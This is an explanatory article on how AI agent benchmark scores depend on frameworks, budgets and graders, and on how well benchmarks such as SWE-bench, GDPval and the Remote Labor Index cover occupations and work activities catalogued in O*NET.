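# What AI agent benchmarks cover, and why their scores rarely allow a controlled comparison of frameworks and models

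## What an agent benchmark score depends on

An AI agent is a language model running inside a software framework that lets it act on an environment in steps and see the result of each step. An agent may open files, run programs or fill in web forms for an hour before it produces a final result. Researchers and companies compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule, usually automatic, for scoring the result. The main score reported is nearly always the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's result satisfies that rule.

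A pass rate depends on more than the model, though people tend to quote it as a fact about the model. The easiest way to see the other factors is to follow a single task from beginning to end.

### One bug report, from instruction to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its 2,294 tasks from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Users file "issues", typically bug reports, and programmers respond with "pull requests", or proposed changes to the code. Each task pairs an issue with a snapshot of the whole repository from before the fix. The agent gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It must return a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The programmers' own fixes, which the agent does not see, changed 33 lines on average. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated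 Issue Resolution* (2026), many later benchmarks keep this format and vary the programming language or the difficulty.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that gives the model a bug report, some instructions and a list of commands. The model replies with a short "thought" and one command, such as a search for a file name, and the framework runs the command and returns the output. In one example, the model has opened a 3,093-line file of equation solvers. The framework shows it a small section of the file, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The model writes that the code needs to check that all the powers in the equation are the same, and gives a command that replaces lines 404 to 407. The framework makes the change and displays the new lines.

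An agent runs in a loop. The framework assembles a context (the text the model sees), the model picks an action, the framework carries it out, and the result, called an observation, goes into the next context. The full record of a run is called its trajectory. Yang and colleagues found that runs usually began with an attempt to reproduce the bug or locate the faulty lines, then alternated between editing and re-running the code. Successful runs with GPT-4 Turbo took a median of 12 steps. If a run reached its $4 limit on model spending, the framework submitted whatever edits existed.

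The grader then applies the patch and runs two sorts of test. Some failed before the programmers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. The others, a median of 51 per task, check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of a patch that repairs seven of ten target tests, which the usual all-or-nothing count scores the same as an empty file.

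The result depended on six things: the task, the environment (here the repository and the software around it), the model, the framework, the budget and the grader. Any of them can cause a failure, and some can cause a success that shouldn't count. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, left web search out of their agent's tools because the bugs are public and a search could turn up the real fix. A grader can also fail good work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes how some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asked for a script without saying where to save it. The tests looked in one particular place, so an agent could write a good script and still fail.

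A score also depends on luck, because a model's output varies from run to run. The same configuration (one model in one framework with one group of settings) can fix a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). Averages hide this variation. When Yang and colleagues ran their agent six times on a 300-task subset, the overall pass rate changed rather little, but the results on individual tasks changed considerably.

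### The three jobs of a framework

Most papers call the framework a "harness" or a "scaffold", and they draw its boundary in different places. The cleanest definition comes from Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks. A framework, for them, is three procedures. C builds the context that the model sees, U executes the model's action and updates the state of the run, and T decides when to stop. Write s for that state, which takes in the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. As long as T(s) = 0, the framework repeats:

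context = C(s)

action ~ model(context)

(observation, new s) = U(s, action)

The sign ~ means that the action is sampled at random from the responses the model might give. The model appears in one of the three lines, and it retains nothing from earlier steps except what C puts back in its input, a point that *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the framework into six components, with separate ones for stored state and verification, but the three jobs are enough to show how a framework can change a score.

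Take the equation-solver bug again, and suppose that some agent fixes it. Keep the model and change one job at a time.

An agent's score depends partly on how the framework manages the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Early in our agent's run, the model makes a broad search that returns a very long output. In a trajectory Lewis reproduces from a different bug, one tool result ran to 26,684 characters, and the framework later cut the copy in the model's view to 512. Lewis compared this approach with a plainer setting, in which the framework keeps old results in view and ends the run when the conversation no longer fits the window, even if the patch is unfinished. Under that setting, our agent may run out of room while it is still reading and never reach line 404. With a deliberately small window, shortening old results and stepping in when the model got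 stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

A score also depends on how the framework executes the model's actions. For example, a model may find the right lines to change but indent the replacement wrongly, which stops a Python file from loading. SWE-agent's edit command checks for such errors, discards the bad edit, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. A framework that writes the text to disk without checking leaves a broken file, and unless the model fixes it, every test that needs the file will fail. Models in 2024 did not recover easily from failed edits. Yang and colleagues found that an attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, which fell to 57.2% once one edit had failed. Switching the check off lowered the pass rate on their 300-task subset from 18% to 15%, a difference of nine tasks, some of which could be due to chance.

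A score also depends on the framework's stopping rule. Suppose the model has made the correct edit but keeps checking it until the money runs out. SWE-agent submits the edit at that point, and the agent passes. With a framework that reported an error and returned nothing, the same work would fail. The people running a benchmark can give every agent the same budget of money, time or text, but what happens as the limit approaches, or when the model starts repeating itself, depends on the framework. Fan and colleagues' framework, for example, detects repeated identical commands and inserts a reminder to try something else.

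Frameworks also differ in how much they leave to the model. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes two designs. In SWE-agent and similar systems, the model selects each action and the framework executes it. In others, the framework moves the work through fixed stages and the model only supplies the output of each stage. A good score from the second kind of system depends partly on the stages its programmers chose.

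### O*NET, and why researchers sort tasks with it

The bug report is also part of someone's job. To say what kind of job it is and how much other work resembles it, researchers need a list of work that is independent of AI benchmarks. Many use O*NET, a free database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors.

O*NET describes work in two cross-cutting ways, one of which is by occupation. The classification it adopted in 2019 has 1,016 occupations, and O*NET collects data on 923 of them. By the August 2026 release, 912 had data from people who do the job or from occupational experts, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). Each occupation has its own list of tasks, rated for importance and frequency. Accountants, for instance, prepare adjusting journal entries. O*NET groups occupations into 23 families, or domains, such as legal work or management.

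The other way goes by work activity, because lists of tasks are hard to compare. The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) recounts that O*NET's predecessor described each occupation in its own terms, and critics objected that this gave no common language for different jobs. Work activities provide a common language because the same activity can appear in many jobs. "Getting information", for example, is part of both an accountant's job and a nurse's. O*NET arranges these activities in three levels of detail and links each occupation's tasks to the most detailed level.

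Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, turned this material into two trees for classifying benchmark tasks. The tree of activities has four main branches: information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others. These divide into nine groups and then 41 activities, which Wang and colleagues call skills. In the research on benchmarks, a skill is therefore a work activity, whereas O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) uses "skills" for other things, including active listening and negotiation.

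On these trees, the equation-solver bug would fall in the "computer and mathematical" domain, under skills such as getting information and working with computers. A great many other benchmark tasks would fall there too. O*NET's occupations have the same codes as official US statistics on employment and pay, so researchers can compare the share of benchmark tasks in a domain with the share of people who work in it, or of the wages they earn. The figures for skills are less exact. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues weight each occupation's employment by how important O*NET rates the activity in that job, and they warn that the result is not a count of the workers who perform it.

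A label on either tree shows that a task is relevant to legal work, for example, but the task may still leave out most of what makes legal work hard. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues make this distinction between relevance and representativeness, and note that many benchmarks use simplified versions of work tasks.

### Three questions for one number

Zhang and colleagues object that readers interpret the same score in three incompatible ways: as a property of the model, as a measure of the field's progress and as a property of the agent. They argue that only the last interpretation is well defined for scores as they now stand. People interested in jobs also want to know how much of some kind of work an agent could do without human help. One pass rate is therefore often used to draw conclusions about the model, the whole agent and a kind of work, although these place quite different demands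 on a benchmark.

Measuring how good a model is requires a controlled comparison, in which every model gets the same tasks, tools, budget and scoring. Zhang and colleagues accept two designs. In one, all the models run in a single framework, and the resulting ranking holds for that framework. In the other, every model runs in every framework, which shows whether the ranking changes between frameworks.

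Which of two models scores higher can depend on the software they run in. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus on all of SWE-bench in two setups. When a search program selected the files and the model wrote its patch in a single attempt, Claude 3 Opus scored 3.79% and GPT-4 Turbo 1.31%. Inside SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.47% and Claude 3 Opus 10.46%. The team had developed SWE-agent for GPT-4 Turbo, which may well explain the reversal. Both models are long out of date (Anthropic reports scores above 80% for newer models on SWE-bench Verified, a more reliable subset of the tasks), and the single-attempt setup is hardly an agent.

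Comparing frameworks requires holding many things fixed. When Wang, Zhao and Ding swap frameworks, they keep the same model version, serving software, context window size, one-hour time limit and random seeds. They also run each pairing of framework and model three times on every task. Without repeated runs of the same configuration on the same tasks, it is impossible to tell a small difference between models from chance.

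A benchmark score has to meet fewer conditions when it is used to judge a whole agent. Someone choosing a coding agent for a company doesn't need to know whether the model or the framework produced the score. Anthropic says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the two working together. The buyer does need tasks that resemble the company's own and a full description of the configuration, because a new version of either part makes a different agent. Reruns matter here too, because they show how consistently the agent succeeds. If it has to work every time, the 42% chance of passing all three runs in Anthropic's example is a better guide than the 75% success rate on a single run.

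The hardest thing to learn from a benchmark is how much of a kind of work an agent could do unaided. The tasks would have to cover the activities that make up the work, at their real size and in roughly their real proportions. The grader would have to accept what an employer would accept, and people would have to leave the difficult parts to the agent. Jimenez and colleagues did not design SWE-bench to measure this. They began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular repositories and kept the roughly one in forty that resolved an issue, came with tests, and installed and ran without errors. This filter makes automatic grading possible, but it favours bugs whose repair a test can confirm. In every case, somebody had already noticed the problem and written it up. The tasks leave out other parts of a programmer's work, such as deciding which bugs are worth fixing or talking a colleague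 out of a bad design.

Even with a perfect sample of tasks, an average score would not show how success declines as tasks get longer or more complex, which measures of autonomy try to capture. A 50% pass rate could come from an agent that completes every short task and no long ones, in which case an employer could give it only the short ones. It could also come from an agent that fails half the time on all kinds of tasks.

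## Sorting 43 benchmarks by occupation and skill

SWE-bench covers one part of one occupation, but researchers have built agent benchmarks for many other kinds of work. In a March 2026 study, Wang and colleagues gathered 43 of them, with 72,342 tasks, to see how much of the labour market they cover. They had a language model place a sample of the tasks on O*NET's two trees, one of occupations and one of work activities. They found that the benchmarks concentrate on computing and include little management, law or engineering, and little of most work that involves dealing with other people. That broad finding holds up well, but several of the percentages are easy to misread, and one that other writers have repeated is probably not a share of jobs.

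To be included, a benchmark had to consist of agent tasks, set in an environment such as a web browser, and at least some of those tasks had to correspond to real work. Eight of the 43 benchmarks test software engineering, and eleven have agents use websites or phone apps. The rest cover general office work, science, planning, social interaction and physical work. Only two cover physical work, because most robotics benchmarks test basic movements such as grasping, or set the goal with a picture, and neither kind fits a list of occupations. Wang and colleagues therefore advise caution about their results for physical jobs.

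### From a task's text to its labels

In one task, an agent checks how a company has categorized its expenses. The task falls under two branches of the occupation tree, "business and financial operations" and "office and administrative support". It falls under all four main branches of the activity tree, because the agent has to find information, think about it, deal with other people and produce something.

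GPT-5 did this labelling. For each task, it received the instructions and the whole tree as text, and picked every path that applied. A path runs from the top of the tree to a specific category, for instance from business and financial operations through accountants to one of the tasks accountants do. GPT-5 found a valid path for 91.2% of tasks on the occupation tree and 95.5% on the activity tree. For most of the others, it answered that no path applied.

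Task instructions often don't specify how the agent will do the work, which can affect the label. "Build a music recommendation system" could count as media work because of its subject or as computing work because it requires programming. Wang and colleagues found that people and GPT-5 sometimes labeled such tasks differently, mostly on two benchmarks, GAIA and ColBench.

The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of its human check. In the main text, two people checked 90 tasks, with agreement rates of 90.9% for occupations and 89.3% for activities. In the appendix, three graduate students graded 20 tasks from each benchmark, which would come to about 850, and agreed with GPT-5's labels 92% and 93% of the time. Either way, agreement was around 90%. In the appendix's version, though, the students judged labels that GPT-5 had already chosen, and accepting a reasonable label is easier than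 arriving at it independently. The check is therefore good evidence that the labels are sensible, but weaker evidence that someone labeling the tasks from scratch would have chosen the same ones.

To save money, the team had GPT-5 label only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. They drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five and stopped when new batches added few new categories. They ended up including every task from the small benchmarks and 300 tasks from most of the larger ones. The team then shuffled each sample 500 times and applied the stopping rule again. It stopped after about 14 tasks on WebShop, an online shopping benchmark whose tasks are very similar, but needed all 175 tasks from TheAgentCompany, which simulates the work of a company. The stopping point varied little between shuffles. But the shuffles only reused sampled tasks, so they could not reveal a kind of work that appears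 only among the 11,951 WebShop tasks left unlabelled.

Sampling also changed how much each benchmark counts. WebShop, ColBench and WorkArena (a benchmark of routine tasks in business software) together contain 49,104 tasks, 68% of the total, but make up 14% of the sample. This is reasonable if the aim is variety, because three repetitive benchmarks would otherwise dominate the other 40. However, 300 similar shopping tasks now outweigh the 220 from GDPval, which OpenAI based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. The weights also don't reflect how often developers use each benchmark.

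### How many kinds of work each benchmark touches

Wang and colleagues summarize a benchmark's variety with a measure they call coverage:

coverage = categories with at least one matching task ÷ all categories

Their definition refers to full paths through a tree, but every percentage they report for occupations is a multiple of 1/23, so they must have counted only the 23 job families at the top. GDPval's 47.8% is 11 of the 23 families, and the 56.5% for all 43 benchmarks is 13. The other 42 benchmarks therefore add only two families to GDPval's 11, and ten families have no matching task in any of them.

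Nearly all the activity percentages are multiples of 1/41, because the finest level has 41 activities. The exceptions are TravelPlanner at 44.4%, DeepPlanning at 33.3% and Behavior-1K, one of the physical benchmarks, at 22.2%. These equal 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, and almost certainly refer to the nine broader groups in the middle of the tree. Touching one of nine groups is much easier than touching one of 41 activities, so these three percentages aren't comparable with the rest. OfficeBench, for example, covers 18 separate activities, yet its 43.9% is slightly lower than TravelPlanner's figure.

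Converted into counts, the results for five well-known benchmarks look like this:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks labelled | Job families, of 23 | Activities, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional work products | 220 | 11 (47.8%) | 24 (58.5%) |
| TheAgentCompany | Work in a simulated company | 175 | 7 (30.4%) | 23 (56.1%) |
| OfficeBench | Office work across several applications | 300 | 9 (39.1%) | 18 (43.9%) |
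| SWE-bench | Fixing bugs | 300 | 3 (13.0%) | 7 (17.1%) |
| SWT-Bench | Writing tests for bug fixes | 300 | 1 (4.3%) | 8 (19.5%) |
| All 43 benchmarks | | 10,288 | 13 (56.5%) | 35 (85.4%) |

GDPval covers the most activities and ties for the most job families with GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant. TheAgentCompany covers fewer job families than OfficeBench but more activities. SWT-Bench covers only one job family, though it involves about as many activities as SWE-bench.

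Coverage is a generous measure because a single matching task is enough to count a whole job family as covered. A benchmark of 23 well-chosen tasks could score 100%, more than twice GDPval's result, without testing any family properly. Coverage also depends heavily on whether it counts job families or occupations. GDPval's 44 occupations fall in almost half of O*NET's job families but make up only 4.3% of its 1,016 occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPval as covering less than 5% of US occupations.

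A varied benchmark can also consist of narrow tasks. ColBench's automatically generated tasks cover 10 job families and 20 activities, nearly as many as GDPval. But each task involves few domains and simple procedures, according to Wang and colleagues, who contrast ColBench with GDPval and TheAgentCompany, where people wrote the tasks. Across all the benchmarks, 77.1% of tasks belong to more than one job family, but only 8.5% belong to more than three. About a quarter (27.0%) need just one activity, while 32.6% need four or more. An agent could do well on many one-activity tasks and still struggle with the expense review, where it has to find the records, apply the company's rules and ask a colleague about an odd receipt.

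The coverage figure for the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, has the opposite problem. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* gives examples such as arranging a song for particular instruments and rendering several interior designs for an apartment. Wang and colleagues had only nine public projects to work with. These touch five families and seven activities, which is a lot for nine tasks, but they are too small a sample to show much about the benchmark as a whole.

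Wang and colleagues' study covered 35 of the 41 activities, but a larger study found benchmarks for fewer of them. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found at least one benchmark for only 24. The other 17 were physical or managerial. At least eleven activities count as covered in Wang and colleagues' study but not in the larger one, which included ten times as many benchmarks.

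Part of the explanation may be that many of the 452 are variants of the same test, such as the general-knowledge exam MMLU, which appears in at least eight versions. The unit of labelling probably matters more. GPT-5 labelled tasks one at a time and could choose several activities for each, which gave it thousands of chances to find a rare activity. The financial-services study labelled whole benchmarks, and did so loosely, listing MMLU under "assisting and caring for others". Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that many O*NET activities do not specify whether the work is digital or physical. A purely digital task can therefore cover an activity that many people mostly do by hand.

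These 41 activities may also not be the right list. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) argues that O*NET's two finer levels are too detailed for people to label benchmarks consistently, and that the broad level's divisions don't suit the paper's purpose. It instead takes 12,611 task statements from occupations that need at least medium preparation and groups them into 18 activities, based on what the worker does to the material and what that produces. The same 43 benchmarks would get a different coverage figure on that list, so these percentages are useful mainly for comparing benchmarks within one scheme.

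### Shares of tasks and shares of jobs

A family counts as covered whether it has one task or thousands, so Wang and colleagues counted labels to see how the tasks are distributed. A task that belongs to two families adds one label to each. The 10,288 sampled tasks produced 19,179 labels, almost two per task.

The table below compares these counts with employment. The job shares come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages*. The first two label shares are calculated from counts in the study's chart of job families. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding while ignoring 92% of the US labor market* reports 8,622 labels for computer and mathematical work, and *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports 3,186 for office and administrative support. Wang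 and colleagues state the other three percentages.

| Job family | Share of benchmark labels | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| Office and administrative support | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| Management | 1.4% | 7.1% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Computer and mathematical work's share of the benchmark labels is about 13 times its share of jobs. Of the 19,179 labels, legal work has roughly 60 and architecture and engineering about 130. The figure for management is less certain. DeepLearning.AI's article gives it 676 labels, which would be 3.5% of the total rather than 1.4%. Even on the higher count, management's share of labels is half its share of jobs. Management is even more underrepresented relative to total pay, which Wang and colleagues calculated by multiplying each occupation's employment by its median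 pay. By that measure, managers earn $1,326 billion a year, more than twice the $564 billion for computer and mathematical occupations, which have about 13 times as many labels.

Some work with few benchmark tasks, such as personal care, is hard for a software agent to do at all because much of it is physical. Management, law and engineering are also neglected, but people do much of this work on computers. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model classify each task in O*NET's descriptions of these jobs as mainly digital or mainly physical. The digital share was 88% for management, 70% for legal work and 71% for architecture and engineering. They see the neglect of these fields as a missed opportunity, since agents could plausibly raise productivity in them soon.

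Those percentages probably overstate how much of the work an agent could take on. The Claude model had to choose between "digital" and "physical", and much of management, such as motivating a subordinate or settling a dispute between two departments, doesn't usefully fit either. "Digital" may well seem the closer fit for such tasks. The figures do show that management involves little manual work.

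The 45% for computing is a share of labels, and the category is broader than programming. If each task can count only once in a family, about 84% of the sampled tasks have one of the 8,622 computing labels. The eight software benchmarks supplied only 2,572 tasks, a quarter of the sample, so at least 6,050 of those labels would belong to tasks from other benchmarks. Many of these tasks involve programming, especially in the science benchmarks, but others may have received the label only because the agent works on a computer. Counted by benchmark, software engineering makes up 25% of the sample and 34% of the full 72,342 tasks, both far above computing's 3.4% of jobs.

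Office work is better covered relative to its share of jobs than the other large fields, with a higher share of labels than of all jobs. DeepLearning.AI's article presents it as neglected because it has far fewer labels than computing but employs 18.2 million people, compared with computing's 5.2 million.

Business and financial work, which accounts for 6.7% of jobs, is one of the few areas besides computing and office work where benchmarks include many long tasks. Wang and colleagues divide the agent's work into meaningful steps, and in most other job families nearly all tasks take six steps or fewer. Design is easy to undercount in this sample because the Remote Labor Index, which includes apartment renderings, contributes nine tasks, while WebShop contributes 300. Agents needed comparatively little help on the design tasks in the sample.

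### Does computing account for 7.6% of jobs or 3.4%?

Wang and colleagues write that computer and mathematical work accounts for 7.6% of US employment. On their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, they put the share of employment outside this field at 92.4%, and The Decoder repeats that figure in its headline. But Wan and colleagues cite the same study for different figures, 39.7% of benchmarking effort against 3.5% of US jobs.

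Official statistics support the lower job share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put computer and mathematical occupations at 3.4% of employment in May 2024, and the share was the same a year later, according to its *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). The study's own chart shows 5.2 million workers in these occupations, which is also 3.4% of total employment of about 153 million. That total follows from the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025), which reports that 8.7 million production workers made up 5.7% of employment.

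If 5.2 million workers were 7.6% of the total, the total would be about 68 million. The 7.6% most likely counts only digital work. Wang and colleagues multiplied each occupation's employment by the digital share of its tasks, which would give a figure close to 7.6% if nearly all computing work and a little under half of all US work is digital. This is an inference, because they do not say they obtained the figure this way. A share of wages fits less well. At average pay of $67,920, total pay is about $10.4 trillion, and $564 billion is 5.4% of that.

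Wan and colleagues' 39.7% is harder to trace. The chart's 8,622 labels are 45.0% of 19,179 and would be 39.7% of about 21,700, so Wan and colleagues may have used another total or another version of the data. This discrepancy matters less than the one over computing's share of jobs. If computing has 3.4% or 3.5% of jobs, its share of labels is 11 to 13 times its share of jobs. Using 7.6%, the figure that others have repeated, gives a ratio of about six and understates the imbalance.

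The choice of comparison also affects whether office work looks overrepresented. Its 16.6% of labels is somewhat high compared with its share of all jobs, but might be too low compared with its share of digital work. Office staff could make up as much as 27% of the digital total (18.2 million out of 68 million), depending on how much of their work is digital.

### Two activities crowd out the rest

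Sorting the same tasks by activity shows a similar imbalance. Benchmarks concentrate on "getting information" and "working with computers". According to The Decoder, "working with computers" has 6,840 tasks, about two thirds of the sample. Several activities have no tasks, including guiding and motivating subordinates and developing teams. Both belong to O*NET's "interacting with others" branch, which Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks cover very little, even though most jobs involve it.

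They emphasize that the two favoured activities account for less than 5% of US employment, but their exact figures, 3.1% for getting information and 2.4% for working with computers, add up to 5.5%. More importantly, a small percentage here does not mean that few people do these things. Nearly every office worker does both. The percentages divide employment, weighted by each activity's importance, among all 41 activities, so the average share is 2.4%. Working with computers is therefore about average, and getting information is above average. The imbalance is that these two ordinary activities receive many benchmark tasks, while others of similar importance receive hardly any.

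Two benchmarks, Sotopia and STSS, deal specifically with social behaviour and supply 340 of the sampled tasks (3.3%). Tasks in other benchmarks can also involve other people, as the expense review does. Social benchmarks are difficult to build because, unlike bug-fixing tasks, they need someone to play the colleague or customer. If a person plays the part, every run costs money and goes differently. If another language model plays it, the score depends partly on how well that model imitates people.

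### Why programming dominates

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience. Researchers build benchmarks where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check automatically, as they are in programming. SWE-bench, for example, took both its instructions and its tests from GitHub. Management and legal work often have ambiguous goals, and it may take a long time to learn whether the work was done well, since a contract can look sound until someone disputes it years later.

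This explanation is plausible, and it fits the better coverage of office work, where a program can check whether a spreadsheet cell contains the right number. But the study did not measure how easy tasks in each field are to specify or check, so it does not test the explanation directly. Other causes would produce much the same pattern. The people who build agent benchmarks tend to be programmers, who know what a realistic programming task looks like. They also have a huge supply of free material in public code repositories, whereas companies keep most contracts and management decisions private.

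Part of the gap comes from looking only at agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues note that many neglected fields already have plenty of single-step tests, such as answering a question or classifying a document. Researchers have seldom built these into longer tasks for agents, and the single-step tests can be a poor substitute. The financial-services study lists only two benchmarks under developing objectives and strategies, and one of them is the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers.

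Some people see the concentration on programming as less of a problem because programming ability carries over to other work. In its article, DeepLearning.AI calls software engineering "an incubator" for other uses of agents and expects broader benchmarks to follow in time. Wang and colleagues partly agree, because software is useful in almost every field and agents that write it well could speed up many kinds of work.

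Some evidence suggests that models that do better than others on one kind of work also tend to do better on other kinds. Wan and colleagues gave ten models requests sorted by O*NET activity, had another model grade the replies, and found that the models ranked similarly from one activity to the next. On requests written by a language model, the average rank correlation was 0.86 between 20 activities well represented in public chat records and 20 that are not. This result concerns single replies from chatbots, and agents may behave differently over many steps. A ranking also shows only which models are better than others, so the best of the ten could still be too unreliable for legal work. Wan and colleagues' tests for individual occupations also predicted GDPval results in those occupations better than general capability tests did, so performance in an occupation depends on more than general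 ability.

Wang and colleagues reply that general software benchmarks miss what is specific to each field. In the expense review, an agent could earn full marks on a coding benchmark for a script that sorts thousands of transactions, yet still put client dinners in the wrong category because it misunderstood the company's policy.

The paper makes three recommendations for new benchmarks. Developers should choose neglected but highly digital fields, such as management and law, or aim for broad coverage. When they generate tasks automatically, they should start from combinations of domains and skills that occur in real jobs. They should score intermediate steps as well as the final result.

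The advice on coverage would be stronger with a minimum number of tasks per field, or a target based on employment, because a single task is enough to raise the current measure. Scoring intermediate steps would show more clearly where agents fail, but writing checkpoints by hand, as TheAgentCompany's developers did, takes a lot of work. Wang and colleagues suggest recording people doing a task and deriving the checkpoints from their steps. That would work best where there is one sensible way to do the task. A bookkeeper might open 50 receipts in turn while an agent reads them all with one script, and a grader looking for the bookkeeper's steps could mark the agent down for using a different method.

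## Benchmarks built from lists of occupations

Some benchmark developers choose the jobs first and then look for tasks, instead of starting from whatever is easy to test. OpenAI built GDPval this way, and JobBench, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam were built in a similar way. Their tasks include drawing up a risk assessment tool for government grants, redesigning a bathroom and simulating how plastic fills a mould. All four leave out a lot of work, partly because of how their developers chose the jobs and partly because a person or a program has to be able to grade the results.

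### Choosing the jobs

According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations by taking the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and favouring the knowledge-work occupations with the largest total pay in each. This gave 44 occupations with 30 tasks each. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the minimum as four. Choosing by total pay favours large occupations, so a small profession is unlikely to be included, however well suited it is to agents.

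Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object in *JobBench* that this approach treats workers as labour to be replaced. They used a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted an AI agent to take over each of their O*NET duties. From the occupations with an average above 3, they chose 35 with high total wages. Reporters, for instance, wanted help checking facts against reference materials. In the resulting task, an agent compares several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, identifies the communities at high risk and assembles material for publication. The GDPval task they compare it with requires an edited article based on sources someone else has already gathered.

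Experts recruited online drafted JobBench's 130 tasks and expanded them with AI tools. Li and colleagues then had several agents attempt each task, and kept it only if the agents together satisfied more than 90% of its grading rubrics. This filter is a sensible way to catch broken tasks, but it also removes sound tasks that no current agent can do. JobBench can therefore measure how often one agent does what some agent has already managed, but it is little help in measuring performance on work beyond all of them.

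The Remote Labor Index takes its projects from the freelance market rather than from a list of occupations. Each project includes a client's brief, the client's files and the work that a paid professional delivered. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports 240 projects in 23 kinds of freelance work, with more than 6,000 hours of professional time in total, or about 25 hours per project. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in all, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Because the projects are freelance, the benchmark includes a lot of design, architecture, animation and audio work, which people often sell by the project. It includes much less of the work of managers and in-house lawyers, which hardly anyone buys as a finished file.

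Agents' Last Exam, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), starts from the widest range of occupations. They screened every occupation in O*NET and kept those whose main products a person can make on a computer. The table compares the four benchmarks and gives the highest score on each that is comparable with other results on the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Basis for choosing the work | Source of the tasks | Grading | Highest score |
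|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Total pay in large sectors | Professionals' own work | Experts compare the result with a professional's | 83.0% wins or ties (GPT-5.4) |
| JobBench | Duties workers want to hand over | Recruited experts, with AI help | A language model applies a checklist | 45.9% of weighted credit (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance market | Paid commissions | People judge whether a client would accept it | 15.8% of projects (Claude Fable 5) |
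| Agents' Last Exam | O*NET occupations with digital products | Experts' past projects | Mostly programs | 24.0% full passes (GPT-5.5) |

GPT-5.5, run in OpenAI's Codex framework with somewhat different settings for each benchmark, scored 42.7% on JobBench, 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. These scores are little help in judging which kind of work is harder, because the benchmarks grade so differently. JobBench gives credit for each part of a task that the agent gets right, Agents' Last Exam counts only tasks with full marks, and the Remote Labor Index counts a freelance project only if the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

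The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% (6 projects) at its release to 15.8% (38 projects) less than eight months later. The models improved, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the newest runs also used stronger frameworks, in which a second agent criticizes each result as a demanding client would and the first agent revises it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two new models, because it costs more per word. The scores therefore measure whole agents, and it's unclear how much of the rise the new models would have achieved in the old frameworks.

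### What Agents' Last Exam covers

Sun and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to screen O*NET's entries for all 1,016 occupations for fit with the benchmark. They then merged closely related entries, which left 117 occupations. They grouped these into 51 subfields by the kind of work and what it produces, and added four newer fields that the official classification does not yet include. The resulting 55 subfields fall into 13 broad domains, including manufacturing, law and animation.

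To be included in the benchmark, work also had to yield products that somebody could evaluate objectively. So although the developers started from occupations, ease of testing still limited what they could include before they collected any tasks. Checking a set of contracts for inconsistencies can meet this requirement, but persuading the other side to accept a clause cannot, nor can most of what O*NET lists under interacting with others.

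Sun and colleagues then used a language model to place earlier benchmarks on their 55 subfields. It placed GDPval in 16, the Remote Labor Index in 14 and SWE-bench in five. It placed the MMLU exam in 26, since a multiple-choice question about law is enough to count for a legal subfield. They report that 16 major benchmarks together leave 13 subfields uncovered. Their table lists only 11 earlier benchmarks, one of them without a placement, so readers can't reproduce the figure of 13 from it. The gap is probably real, since Wang and colleagues found a similar one with a different method. Agents' Last Exam itself covers all 55 because its developers drew up the list and then collected tasks to fill it.

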